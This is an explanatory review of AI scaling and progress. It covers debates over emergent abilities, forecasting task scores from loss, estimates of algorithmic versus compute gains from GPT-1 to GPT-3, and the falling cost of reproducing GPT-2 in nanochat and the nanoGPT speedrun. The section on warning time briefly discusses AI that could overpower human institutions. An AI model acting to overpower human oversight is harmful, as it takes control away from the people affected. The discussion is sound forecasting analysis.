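Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-3 family. When they measured how many tokens of an arithmetic answer would have to change to make it correct, the improvement looked gradual rather than sudden. With more test questions, they also detected small but real accuracy in models that had seemed to have none. In BIG-Bench, the large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the abilities reported as emergent had appeared under two scoring methods. One is exact match, and the other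 gives full credit when the model ranks the right option first and none otherwise. They also chose scores that made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

The same formula can be applied in reverse to GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. If an answer has about three digits, the scores imply an accuracy per digit of roughly 0.21 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, 0.44 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.93 for the largest. Guessing would give 0.1, so the 6.7-billion-parameter model had apparently begun to learn addition even though it got under 1% of the sums right. But accuracy per digit still doubled when the model size doubled, so the scoring method explains why scores stayed flat among the smaller models better than it explains why they then rose so steeply. These estimates are crude because one failure to carry can make several digits wrong.

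The choice of tasks can add to the effect. One commenter on the 2021 exchange reported early BIG-Bench results in which the average score rose slowly up to about 10 billion parameters and much faster after that. Another pointed out that scores between zero and one tend to follow an S-curve, and that the benchmark's contributors may have preferred tasks existing models couldn't do. If many of the tasks start near the bottom of their curves, the average score will seem to accelerate when larger models arrive.

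The all-or-nothing score is still legitimate. A bank has no use for a sum with four correct digits out of five, and a program with one wrong line may not run. A model's usefulness can therefore jump while a finer measure rises smoothly. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact matching could hide gradual improvement, and they found that the loss on some emergent tasks was falling while accuracy was still near chance. The scoring critique weakens the claim that such jumps are unpredictable much more than the claim that they happen. Someone tracking accuracy per digit might have seen the gain in addition coming.

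### Predicting scores from loss

More recent work has tested whether forecasters can do this in practice, with mixed results. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted accuracy in two steps. They trained a set of small models and fitted a formula that predicts the loss on a task's correct answers from model size and the amount of training text. They then fitted an S-curve that predicts accuracy from that loss. The small models took about 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy.

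*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is much less encouraging. It re-examines existing data on how task scores change with scale and finds predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different text collection, could alter the pattern completely. The two-step method's successes may therefore depend on picking tasks where it works.

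Multiple-choice tests show one reason for the difficulty. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the most tempting wrong one 0.01, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it now gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change, and the usual loss does not include them.

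The two-step method also works only when small models already show some signal on the task, as they do on familiar benchmarks. This is least likely for the abilities that Yudkowsky worries about, which no model has shown and nobody has a test for. The later research therefore supports Christiano on many of the known examples of sudden gains, but Gwern's complaint that a loss curve can't be used to predict which ability comes next still largely holds.

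### Warning time and dates

The dispute matters mainly for takeoff speed and for how much warning people would get. On Christiano's view, AI would have large and visible effects for years before it could overpower human institutions, so governments and researchers would have time to respond. If Yudkowsky is right, the last safe system and the first dangerous one might be only months or days apart, and there would be little economic evidence to tell them apart.

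Smooth progress can still be fast. Christiano described a future in which AI doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years (12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months). The curve has no break, but half of the total time has passed by the end of the first doubling. Physical limits would stop such a process at some point, but might not do so early enough to give people more time.

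Sudden progress can also be a long way off, since the existence of a threshold doesn't indicate how far away it is. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised if ten years passed with many impressive products and no general intelligence.

The vocabulary makes the two questions easy to confuse. Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, meaning sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from the present. Both claims can be true because the two men were measuring from different points.

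The dispute affects timelines indirectly, by changing what a forecaster can conclude from an economy that looks normal. If large economic effects must come years before transformative AI, their absence rules out a very early date. Christiano accepted this in 2021, when he said his prediction would prove wrong if AI had remade the world beyond recognition by 2025. Someone who thinks a threshold is possible has to leave some probability on early dates even when growth is normal. For the same reason, they can't take a run of impressive models as proof that the threshold is near.

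## Ablation experiments on how much came from better algorithms

The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-3 came with almost no change in architecture, but that doesn't show that it came almost entirely from money and chips. Researchers also count the rule for updating the parameters, the learning-rate schedule and the division of compute between parameters and text as algorithms. And because all three models are Transformers, comparing them can't show how much the Transformer itself contributed.

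### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed for a given result, lets researchers compare an idea with a purchase of more chips. If an old design takes 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and a new one takes 5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 2. At other levels the gain may be different, as in this invented example:

| Loss to reach | Compute with the old design | Compute with the new design | Gain |
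|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 |
| 2.8 | 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 4 |
| 2.6 | 10²² | 1.25 × 10²¹ | 8 |

The gain in the table is scale-dependent, so a single figure for it means little unless you also know the budget. An invention whose gain stayed at 2 in every row would be scale-invariant, and would help a student with one graphics card as much as a large company.

### An estimate from 231 published models

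Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain for language models from published results. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, amount of training text and perplexity on Wikipedia text or the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a scaling law in which the number of parameters N is replaced by an effective number that grows with the publication date Y:

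N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

The formula treats training tokens in the same way. A model published a year later therefore counts as if it had more parameters and more training text, and the fit determines how much more of each. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. In their preferred one, the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

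Extrapolating about this rate of progress from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, though Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more, roughly 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

They also divided the improvement between particular pairs of models, by averaging what each factor adds over every order in which one could add them:

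| Earlier model | Later model | Larger size and more text | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

The formula makes efficiency depend only on the date, so it assigns GPT-3 the average progress of the years since 2018, whatever OpenAI did or didn't change. The last two rows therefore don't confirm that better algorithms contributed almost nothing to the GPT series, although they seem to. Ho and colleagues warn that their method isn't reliable for short periods or single innovations. It also can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text.

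A more basic difficulty is that compute and algorithms improved together. If nearly every later model has both more compute and better methods, many ways of dividing the credit between them fit the data about equally well. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that companies choose how much to scale after seeing how good their algorithms are. A company with better methods may also have the largest datasets, or may decide it can win without them. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year produced estimates of 16.5% in one case and 93% in the other.

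Whitfill also compares the fit with controlled experiments, in which the exponent for training text is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If the fit underestimates the effect of extra text, it attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time and could overstate the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. Applied to the whole estimate, a rate nine times slower would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to threefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two results could differ for many other reasons. Still, Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

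### Removing one innovation at a time

Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides which model gets which method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, later revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran ablation experiments on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version. After retuning the learning rate, they measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which all of them could reach.

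| Newer method | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each part of a layer | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | The 2017 Transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside the feed-forward part | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
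| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

OpenAI made the first of these changes, moving the normalisation, between GPT-1 and GPT-2. This seemingly routine change may therefore have helped almost as much as doubling the compute.

However, the individual gains overstate what the changes achieved together. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to make what they call a Retro Transformer, the modern version's advantage was only 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. An old component probably performs worse in a modern network than it did alongside other components of its time.

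Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern over the whole path from an LSTM, the older recurrent design, to the modern Transformer. The combined gain was 7.9-fold, compared with a predicted 21.7-fold. They then added estimates from other papers for three improvements they hadn't tested: better training text (3-fold), better division of text into tokens (1.6-fold), and mixture of experts, a design that runs only some parts of the network for each token (2-fold). The total was only about 76-fold, or about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

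### Gains that grow with compute

Small models might show small gains because the largest gains need more compute. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern Transformers, Retro Transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes, the smallest with about 1.6 million parameters and the largest with 29 million. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove, and fitted a power law in compute C to the rest:

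L − 1.9 = A × C^−α

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Increasing compute tenfold therefore removes about 19% of the reducible loss for either Transformer but only 14% for the LSTM. The changes made to Transformers since 2017 shift the curve slightly and hardly alter its slope, whereas moving from LSTMs to Transformers makes it steeper. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss within the tested range, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss.

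Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They got a total gain of about 3,360-fold over LSTMs, which is the product of three factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of compute between parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
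| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares are calculated on a log scale because the factors multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The first two sources together make up 88%. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better text, better tokenization, many small innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the difference.

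Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had proposed a similar distinction between advances that help at any scale and those that mainly help at large scale. From the translation results in the original Transformer paper, they estimated that the design gave the same benefit as using 20 to 50 times as much compute. For example, the best earlier English–German system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a Transformer did better with 3.3 × 10¹⁸. They also trained small GPT-2-style models at two sizes. The advances they classed as independent of compute gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Those they classed as dependent on compute made the smaller models worse and had almost no net effect on the larger ones.

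Sparse attention, the one architectural change between GPT-2 and GPT-3, belongs to the second group. Sanderson and colleagues estimate its gain at 4.8 to 7, but they expect it to help mainly with very long texts. GPT-3's context was only 2,048 tokens, so the model probably gained much less.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure depends on extending a straight line by another five orders of magnitude, over which small errors in the slope matter a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The move to Transformers and the better division of compute accounted for most of the gain in every version, which makes that conclusion more reliable than any of the multipliers.

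The baseline may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap. But they trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had found that Transformers do better than LSTMs mainly on tokens late in a long passage, so short sequences could understate the Transformer's advantage.

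Later innovations may deserve more credit too. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, cites two papers in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute. One puts the gain at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2-fold gain. If either paper is right, mixture of experts becomes more valuable with scale, as the Transformer did.

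*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that past progress was biased toward large scale, which seems too strong for experiments this small. Ho gives the finding a good deal of weight but doesn't want to rely on one paper, and would like the experiment repeated with more compute. Published results are unlikely to settle the matter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a newer estimate based on benchmark scores, had too few suitable models at widely different levels of compute to test for scale dependence.

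### One invention that looks like steady progress

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method is the baseline. Suppose the company in the invented example adopts the new design and then changes only its compute budget, which grows fivefold each year, from 5 × 10¹⁹ to 2.5 × 10²⁰ and then 1.25 × 10²¹ FLOP. Measured against the old design, its efficiency gain is a factor of 2 in the first year, 4 in the second and 8 in the third. The company seems to double its algorithmic efficiency every year, though it has used the same design throughout. Measured against the new design, the gain is a factor of 1 every year, which means no progress.

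Gundlach and colleagues calculated this for real designs. They took a series of modern Transformers with mixture of experts and let compute grow 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. The series improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary modern Transformers stays at twofold.

The same calculation applies to the GPT series. If both designs follow the fitted power laws, the ratio of the compute an LSTM needs to the compute C of the Transformer it matches grows as C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33. Training compute grew about 4,500-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3, which would increase this ratio roughly 16-fold. An observer who used LSTMs as the baseline would record the increase as two years of rapid algorithmic progress, although it would come entirely from training with more compute on an architecture invented in 2017, a year before GPT-1.

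On these fits, an LSTM trained with as much compute as GPT-3 would reach about the same loss as a Transformer trained with 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is close to the lower estimates for GPT-2. This figure is rough because it extends the LSTM curve more than a millionfold beyond its data. But it suggests that scale and the Transformer are complementary explanations of GPT-3, since the architecture made the extra compute much more useful and most of its advantage appeared only at that scale.

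An earlier version of the paper estimated the total gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold. Forethought concludes from that version that the gain would have been only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, with nearly all of it coming from the move to Transformers.

### Better results without a new architecture

The second factor in the extrapolation is how compute is divided between parameters and text. It shows most directly that algorithms can improve while the architecture stays the same. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter, in line with Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tested that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by training over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters.

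In one set of experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. For each budget, a mid-sized model did best. Smaller models did worse, and so did larger ones, because they used up the compute before processing enough text. As budgets rose, the best size and the best amount of text grew in about equal proportion. The researchers think the earlier work favoured larger models partly because it used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have.

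DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. This took the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

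With the constants they fitted, the 2022 formula for the loss shows where GPT-3 fell short:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For GPT-3, the unavoidable loss (1.69), the loss due to limited size (0.061) and the loss due to limited text (0.251) add up to 2.002. For Chinchilla, the same terms are 1.69, 0.083 and 0.163, which add up to 1.937 before rounding. Limited text added about four times as much to GPT-3's loss as limited size did. Chinchilla's total is lower because training on more text reduces the loss by 0.088, while its smaller size raises it by only 0.022.

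Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later found mistakes in these constants (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). The fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding made the errors worse. The published formula implies that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, which contradicts Chinchilla's design. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph, and their new fit gives a ratio of about 20.

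Chinchilla also took 1.9 times as much compute as GPT-3, so part of its lower loss comes from the larger budget. To isolate the effect of the better division, one can calculate the smallest budget that would have reached GPT-3's predicted loss:

| Constants | Predicted loss, GPT-3 | Predicted loss, Chinchilla | GPT-3's compute divided by the smallest sufficient budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2.002 | 1.937 | 3.0 |
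| Corrected | 2.009 | 1.974 | 1.6 |

With the corrected constants, a model with 41 billion parameters trained on about 780 billion tokens would have matched GPT-3 with 60% of the training compute. It would also have needed much less compute to run, because it would have been less than a quarter of the size. These are predictions for models trained on DeepMind's text, not measurements of GPT-3. Even so, the lower estimate of a 1.6-fold gain is larger than the 1.33-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for four newer components combined.

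This gain also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the old advice makes almost no difference at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, but that the penalty grows with more compute. Researchers working only with small models were therefore unlikely to notice the mistake.

### Text and trainability

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiments can't show how much better text helped. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied the text as well as the model design. For each stage from 2019 to 2025, they chose a typical public model design and a typical public text collection, beginning with GPT-2 and a recreation of its web text. They then trained small models with different combinations of design and text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different texts aren't comparable.

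With 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching to the newest text improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching to the newest model design as much as using 3.7 times. This makes it more likely that some of the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-3 came from OpenAI's work on choosing and filtering text. It doesn't measure how much, because the comparison starts with GPT-2's text and leaves out novels. The advantage of clean text may also shrink in larger models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text.

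Patel and Han also object to measuring model design by efficiency alone. They think it mainly contributed by making large amounts of compute usable. As networks get deeper and runs get longer, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much research goes into preventing this. An ablation on a network with a few million parameters can't measure the value of a change that keeps a 96-layer network from failing, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge for several of the components they tested. The changes to normalisation and starting weights in GPT-2 could therefore have mattered more than their measured gains suggest, but nobody has published a GPT-3-sized run without them to show how much more.

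### The return on an earlier insight

The GPT series shows what happened when OpenAI put more compute and text into one very good idea, the Transformer. Even GPT-1 used it, so the series has no model without it for comparison. The small architectural differences between the models are therefore weak evidence about how much insight matters. They are better evidence that one insight can remain useful for a long time, since researchers made effective use of several thousand times more compute without replacing the Transformer.

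Smooth scaling can't show that the present design is good enough either. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, LSTMs also improved steadily with compute, closely following a power law. A forecaster who saw just that curve could have concluded that LSTMs needed only more scale, and couldn't have learned from it that a steeper curve existed. On small budgets, the Transformer's advantage might have looked modest.

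More compute could make the next invention like the Transformer easier to find. Forethought argues that at today's budgets even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so researchers could hardly have missed it for long. If that is generally true, a forecaster can't treat scale and insight as separate inputs, because spending on scale also helps to produce insight. But the argument assumes that a better design exists and that someone tries it. GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were built on the same design, so they can't show whether general intelligence requires another such invention, or how long it would take to find.

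## Training GPT-2 again for under 100 dollars

From GPT-1 to GPT-3, OpenAI used more compute for each model and measured how much the models improved. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy instead kept the result fixed and measured how much its cost had fallen, using nanochat, his small open-source program for training language models. In a note reposted by Willison, he reported matching GPT-2 for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original run in 2019. The new run took 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips in one machine. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

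"Matching" means reaching GPT-2's CORE score, an average over 22 tests that include school science questions. On each test, guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. GPT-2 scored 0.2565, and nanochat's January model scored 0.2585. Both models are very weak by current standards, and Karpathy compares talking to his with talking to a kindergartener. His model is still a Transformer, though many of its parts are newer than GPT-2's.

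Karpathy also keeps a leaderboard of the time needed to beat GPT-2's score on the same kind of machine:

| Date (2026) | Hours | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | 8-bit arithmetic in most of the network |
| 5 February | 2.76 | Larger batches |
| 4 March | 2.02 | Different training text |
| By 11 March | 1.80 | About 20 changes found by AI agents |
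| 14 March | 1.65 | More changes from the same agent system |

The first four entries come from the project's page, Karpathy's *nanochat*. The fifth comes from The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). The last entry was still the record in June, according to RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automated summary of the project. Karpathy gives a price of $24 an hour for such a machine, so 1.65 hours cost about $40, and the total drop in cost is close to 1,100-fold.

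### Dividing the 600-fold fall

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests how the January figure might break down in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026):

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Engineering optimisations | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better training text | 8 | 33% |

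Only the hardware factor has a source. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, which compounds to a factor of about 6 over seven years. Byrnes chose the other three to fit his general view of the field and to multiply to 600. He presents them as a quick plausibility check and says he has never trained a language model.

Byrnes distinguishes learning algorithms, which include the architecture and the rule for updating parameters, from optimisations, which make the same calculation run faster on particular chips, for example by using less precise numbers or moving data around less. He argues that the gains from optimisations can't keep accumulating year after year, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its peak speed and a number can't take up less than one bit.

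Byrnes uses this ceiling to question a much faster estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that such progress was worth about fourfold a year. Byrnes thinks the guess implies at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years and suspects that some of it is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its utilisation (the share of the chips' peak speed it achieves) drops from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. If its engineers restore utilisation to 60%, the company could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But anyone who also counts the new chips at 60% utilisation has counted that gain twice. Nanochat can't settle the disagreement because Amodei was describing companies at the frontier.

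### What is known about the original run

The number of operations in each run gives a partial check on Byrnes's guess. The cost of a run is

cost = operations / (peak operations per dollar × utilisation)

so the fall in cost is the product of cheaper hardware, better utilisation and fewer operations. Documentation hosted by Mintlify gives 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations for the January run. Each chip therefore performed about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, half of an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic.

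GPT-2's side of the calculation is much less certain. Karpathy says that OpenAI used "32 TPU v3 chips" at $8 an hour each, but $8 was Google's price for a device with four chips and eight processor cores. Thirty-two such devices have 256 cores, and programmerraja's guide to the code, *Nanochat*, lists GPT-2's hardware as 256 TPU v3 units. So Karpathy probably meant 32 devices, which would give OpenAI four times the computing power for the same money.

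The number of passes GPT-2 made over its text is also unknown. Karpathy puts the total at 100 billion tokens, or ten passes. Epoch AI considers twelve passes the most likely number but uses twenty in its estimate, because the true number could be much higher. The possibilities divide the saving quite differently:

| Assumption about GPT-2 | Cheaper hardware | Better utilisation | Fewer operations |
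|---|---|---|---|
| 32 single chips, 10 passes | 22 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 32 four-chip devices, 10 passes | 5.5 | 5 | 21 |
| 32 four-chip devices, 20 passes | 5.5 | 2.5 | 43 |
| Byrnes's guess | 6 | 2.5 | 40 |

(The 40 in the last row is Byrnes's factor for algorithms times his factor for text, since both reduce the number of operations.)

His guess is close to the third row. If GPT-2 made only ten passes, though, engineering would account for twice as much of the saving as he estimates, and algorithms and text together for about half as much. The second row implies that OpenAI's utilisation in 2019 was only about 10%, which is low but possible. If the 32 units were single chips, cheaper hardware would explain nearly half of the saving on a log scale.

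The January run also used far less text. It trained on 16,704 batches of about half a million tokens, or 8.8 billion tokens, which is less than one pass over GPT-2's text. The operation count implies that the run used about 0.8 billion parameters for each token, roughly half of GPT-2's number. If GPT-2 made ten passes over its text, the 21-fold reduction in operations is an 11-fold reduction in tokens times a 1.9-fold reduction in parameters used per token. Better text could be one reason the run needed fewer tokens. A better rule for updating the parameters could be another, because it also lets a model learn more from each token.

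### The nanoGPT speedrun

A contest that keeps the text fixed helps separate these causes. In the nanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, people compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. In an April 2026 note, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors. These records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A June post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) reports that an automated research system cut it further, to 77 seconds.

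Hans Gundlach, who led the ablation experiments on Transformers and LSTMs, analysed the contest in 2026. With the help of AI tools, he estimated how many operations each record took and found that nearly all of the gain came from reducing that number. Faster execution contributed only about 1.1-fold, partly because the starting code was already well optimised. He concluded that, with the text held fixed, algorithms had improved by about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 30-fold in total.

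It makes sense to spread the gains of the two-year contest over seven years because the contestants started with a design close to GPT-2's and spent much of the first year catching up with published research. METR found only one original idea among the first 20 records. Over the whole contest, ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold gain, adapted ideas a 3-fold gain and new ideas a 1.6-fold gain. So most of the 31-fold gain probably reflects what researchers had learned since 2019.

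Gundlach estimated the contribution of data from an earlier project, in which Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 for $672 in 2024. Karpathy trained on FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb selected for educational value. A model the size of the largest GPT-2 needed fewer than 30 billion tokens to match the original's score on HellaSwag, the test of choosing the right ending. A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 needed fewer than 10 billion to match its original. If each original model was trained on 100 billion tokens, the data saving is over threefold for the largest size and about tenfold for the smallest. Including the tenfold saving raises Gundlach's rate from 1.6-fold to about 2.2-fold a year.

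Gundlach's estimate that hardware had become about ten times cheaper by 2024 is too high, because it uses a speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for the H100. The chip reaches that speed in 16-bit arithmetic only if half of one set of the numbers it multiplies are zeros in a fixed pattern, which isn't the case in ordinary training. At the chip's normal peak speed, hardware became about 5.5 times cheaper, close to Byrnes's figure. The saving Gundlach attributes to engineering then grows from about twofold to about fourfold.

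METR also compares his total of roughly 75-fold with Parker Whitfill's estimate of 707-fold, but these measure different things. The 75-fold figure is the fall in cost from about $50,000 to $672, which includes the effect of cheaper chips and ends in 2024. Whitfill estimated how much faster training had become by 2026 on unchanged hardware. The two estimates are close for operations alone, at 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

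### Better text or better use of it

| | Byrnes | Gundlach |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | 5-fold (1.3 a year) | About 30-fold (1.6 a year) |
| Data | 8-fold (1.3 a year) | About 10-fold (1.4 a year) |
| Both | 40-fold (1.7 a year) | About 300-fold (2.2 a year) |
| Size of model | Largest GPT-2 | Smallest GPT-2 |

Gundlach's total is much larger than the 21- to 43-fold saving in operations that nanochat achieved in January. Part of the difference comes from model size, because his total falls to about 90-fold with the threefold data saving for the largest GPT-2. The later nanochat records close some of the remaining gap, and the rest may be gains that work only in the speedrun.

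Byrnes and Gundlach give similar figures for data but mean different things by them. Byrnes means the quality of the text. GPT-2 learned from whatever pages Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat's January model learned from text that people had selected far more carefully. Gundlach thinks better text alone accounts for only a two- to fourfold saving and the rest comes from using text better. OpenAI showed GPT-2 the same pages over and over, and a model learns less from a repeated page than from a new one.

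OpenAI may also have trained the smallest GPT-2 for much too long. With 100 billion tokens, it would have seen about 800 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's researchers later recommended about 20. The last tens of billions of tokens would have improved the model only slightly, so even slightly better text could replace them. This would explain why the data saving is much larger for the smallest model. Training for so long would also make the saving depend directly on the number of passes, which is unknown. With twenty passes instead of ten, each of Gundlach's data factors doubles.

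There is some direct evidence that the quality of training text matters. When nanochat switched to ClimbMix, a text collection from Nvidia, the record training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, even though the project had already been using selected text. This one change made training 1.4 times faster, a larger gain than 8-bit arithmetic and larger batches achieved together. A little of the speedup may be because the new model beat GPT-2 by a smaller margin. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, newer text helped more than newer model designs did, which also supports Byrnes.

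All of this evidence comes from benchmarks, which may favour models trained on educational text. CORE includes science questions like those in textbooks and lessons, so a model trained on such material can match GPT-2's average score while being worse at continuing a news story or a forum argument. Byrnes's 8-fold figure is best read as the saving in reaching a given test score. The saving for predicting ordinary web text could be much smaller.

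### Why an old result is easier to reach

Karpathy knew that GPT-2's score was possible and could use seven years of published work to reach it. He could also use text selected with the help of larger models. To build FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 rate web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier on those ratings to filter the rest. Nobody could have done this in 2019. A company training the world's most capable model has no better model to select its text, so it can't rely on such savings as much.

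Some speedrun improvements also depend on the small size of the model. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that dropping the first layer's feed-forward part saved a second and a half. This change might harm a large network but not a small one, or the reverse. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that he doesn't expect some of the tricks to carry over to larger models. Others clearly do, such as Muon, a rule for updating parameters that came out of the speedrun. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large models, have since used it.

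To exclude narrow tricks, Nanochat accepts only changes that work for networks of different depths. That makes its savings more credible than the speedrun's, though all of its models are tiny compared with GPT-3. Tests on small models can also underestimate progress. In Gundlach's earlier experiments, the biggest algorithmic gains grew with compute, and neither project would detect a method that only helps in runs that cost millions of dollars.

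### The human effort behind further savings

In July 2026, METR estimated that people had put about 1,650 hours into the speedrun by April 2026, which is roughly $250,000 of labour at $150 an hour. METR based this on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates for the records the interviews didn't cover. The two contributors said they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8%.

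The first 18 records cost only about $200 for each 1% cut in training time, because most of the ideas already existed. Later records took about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1%. At that rate, halving the time again would take around 1,100 hours, or $170,000. A single run costs only about 50 cents, so the effort makes economic sense only if some of the ideas work in much larger runs.

METR expected each further 1% cut in training time to cost more, but the cost stayed about the same as the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. The researchers doubt this would hold over a wider range. Their figures are very uncertain and probably too low, since they leave out the work behind published ideas and much of the time people spend thinking. The contributors said they had spent most of their hours on ideas that failed, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

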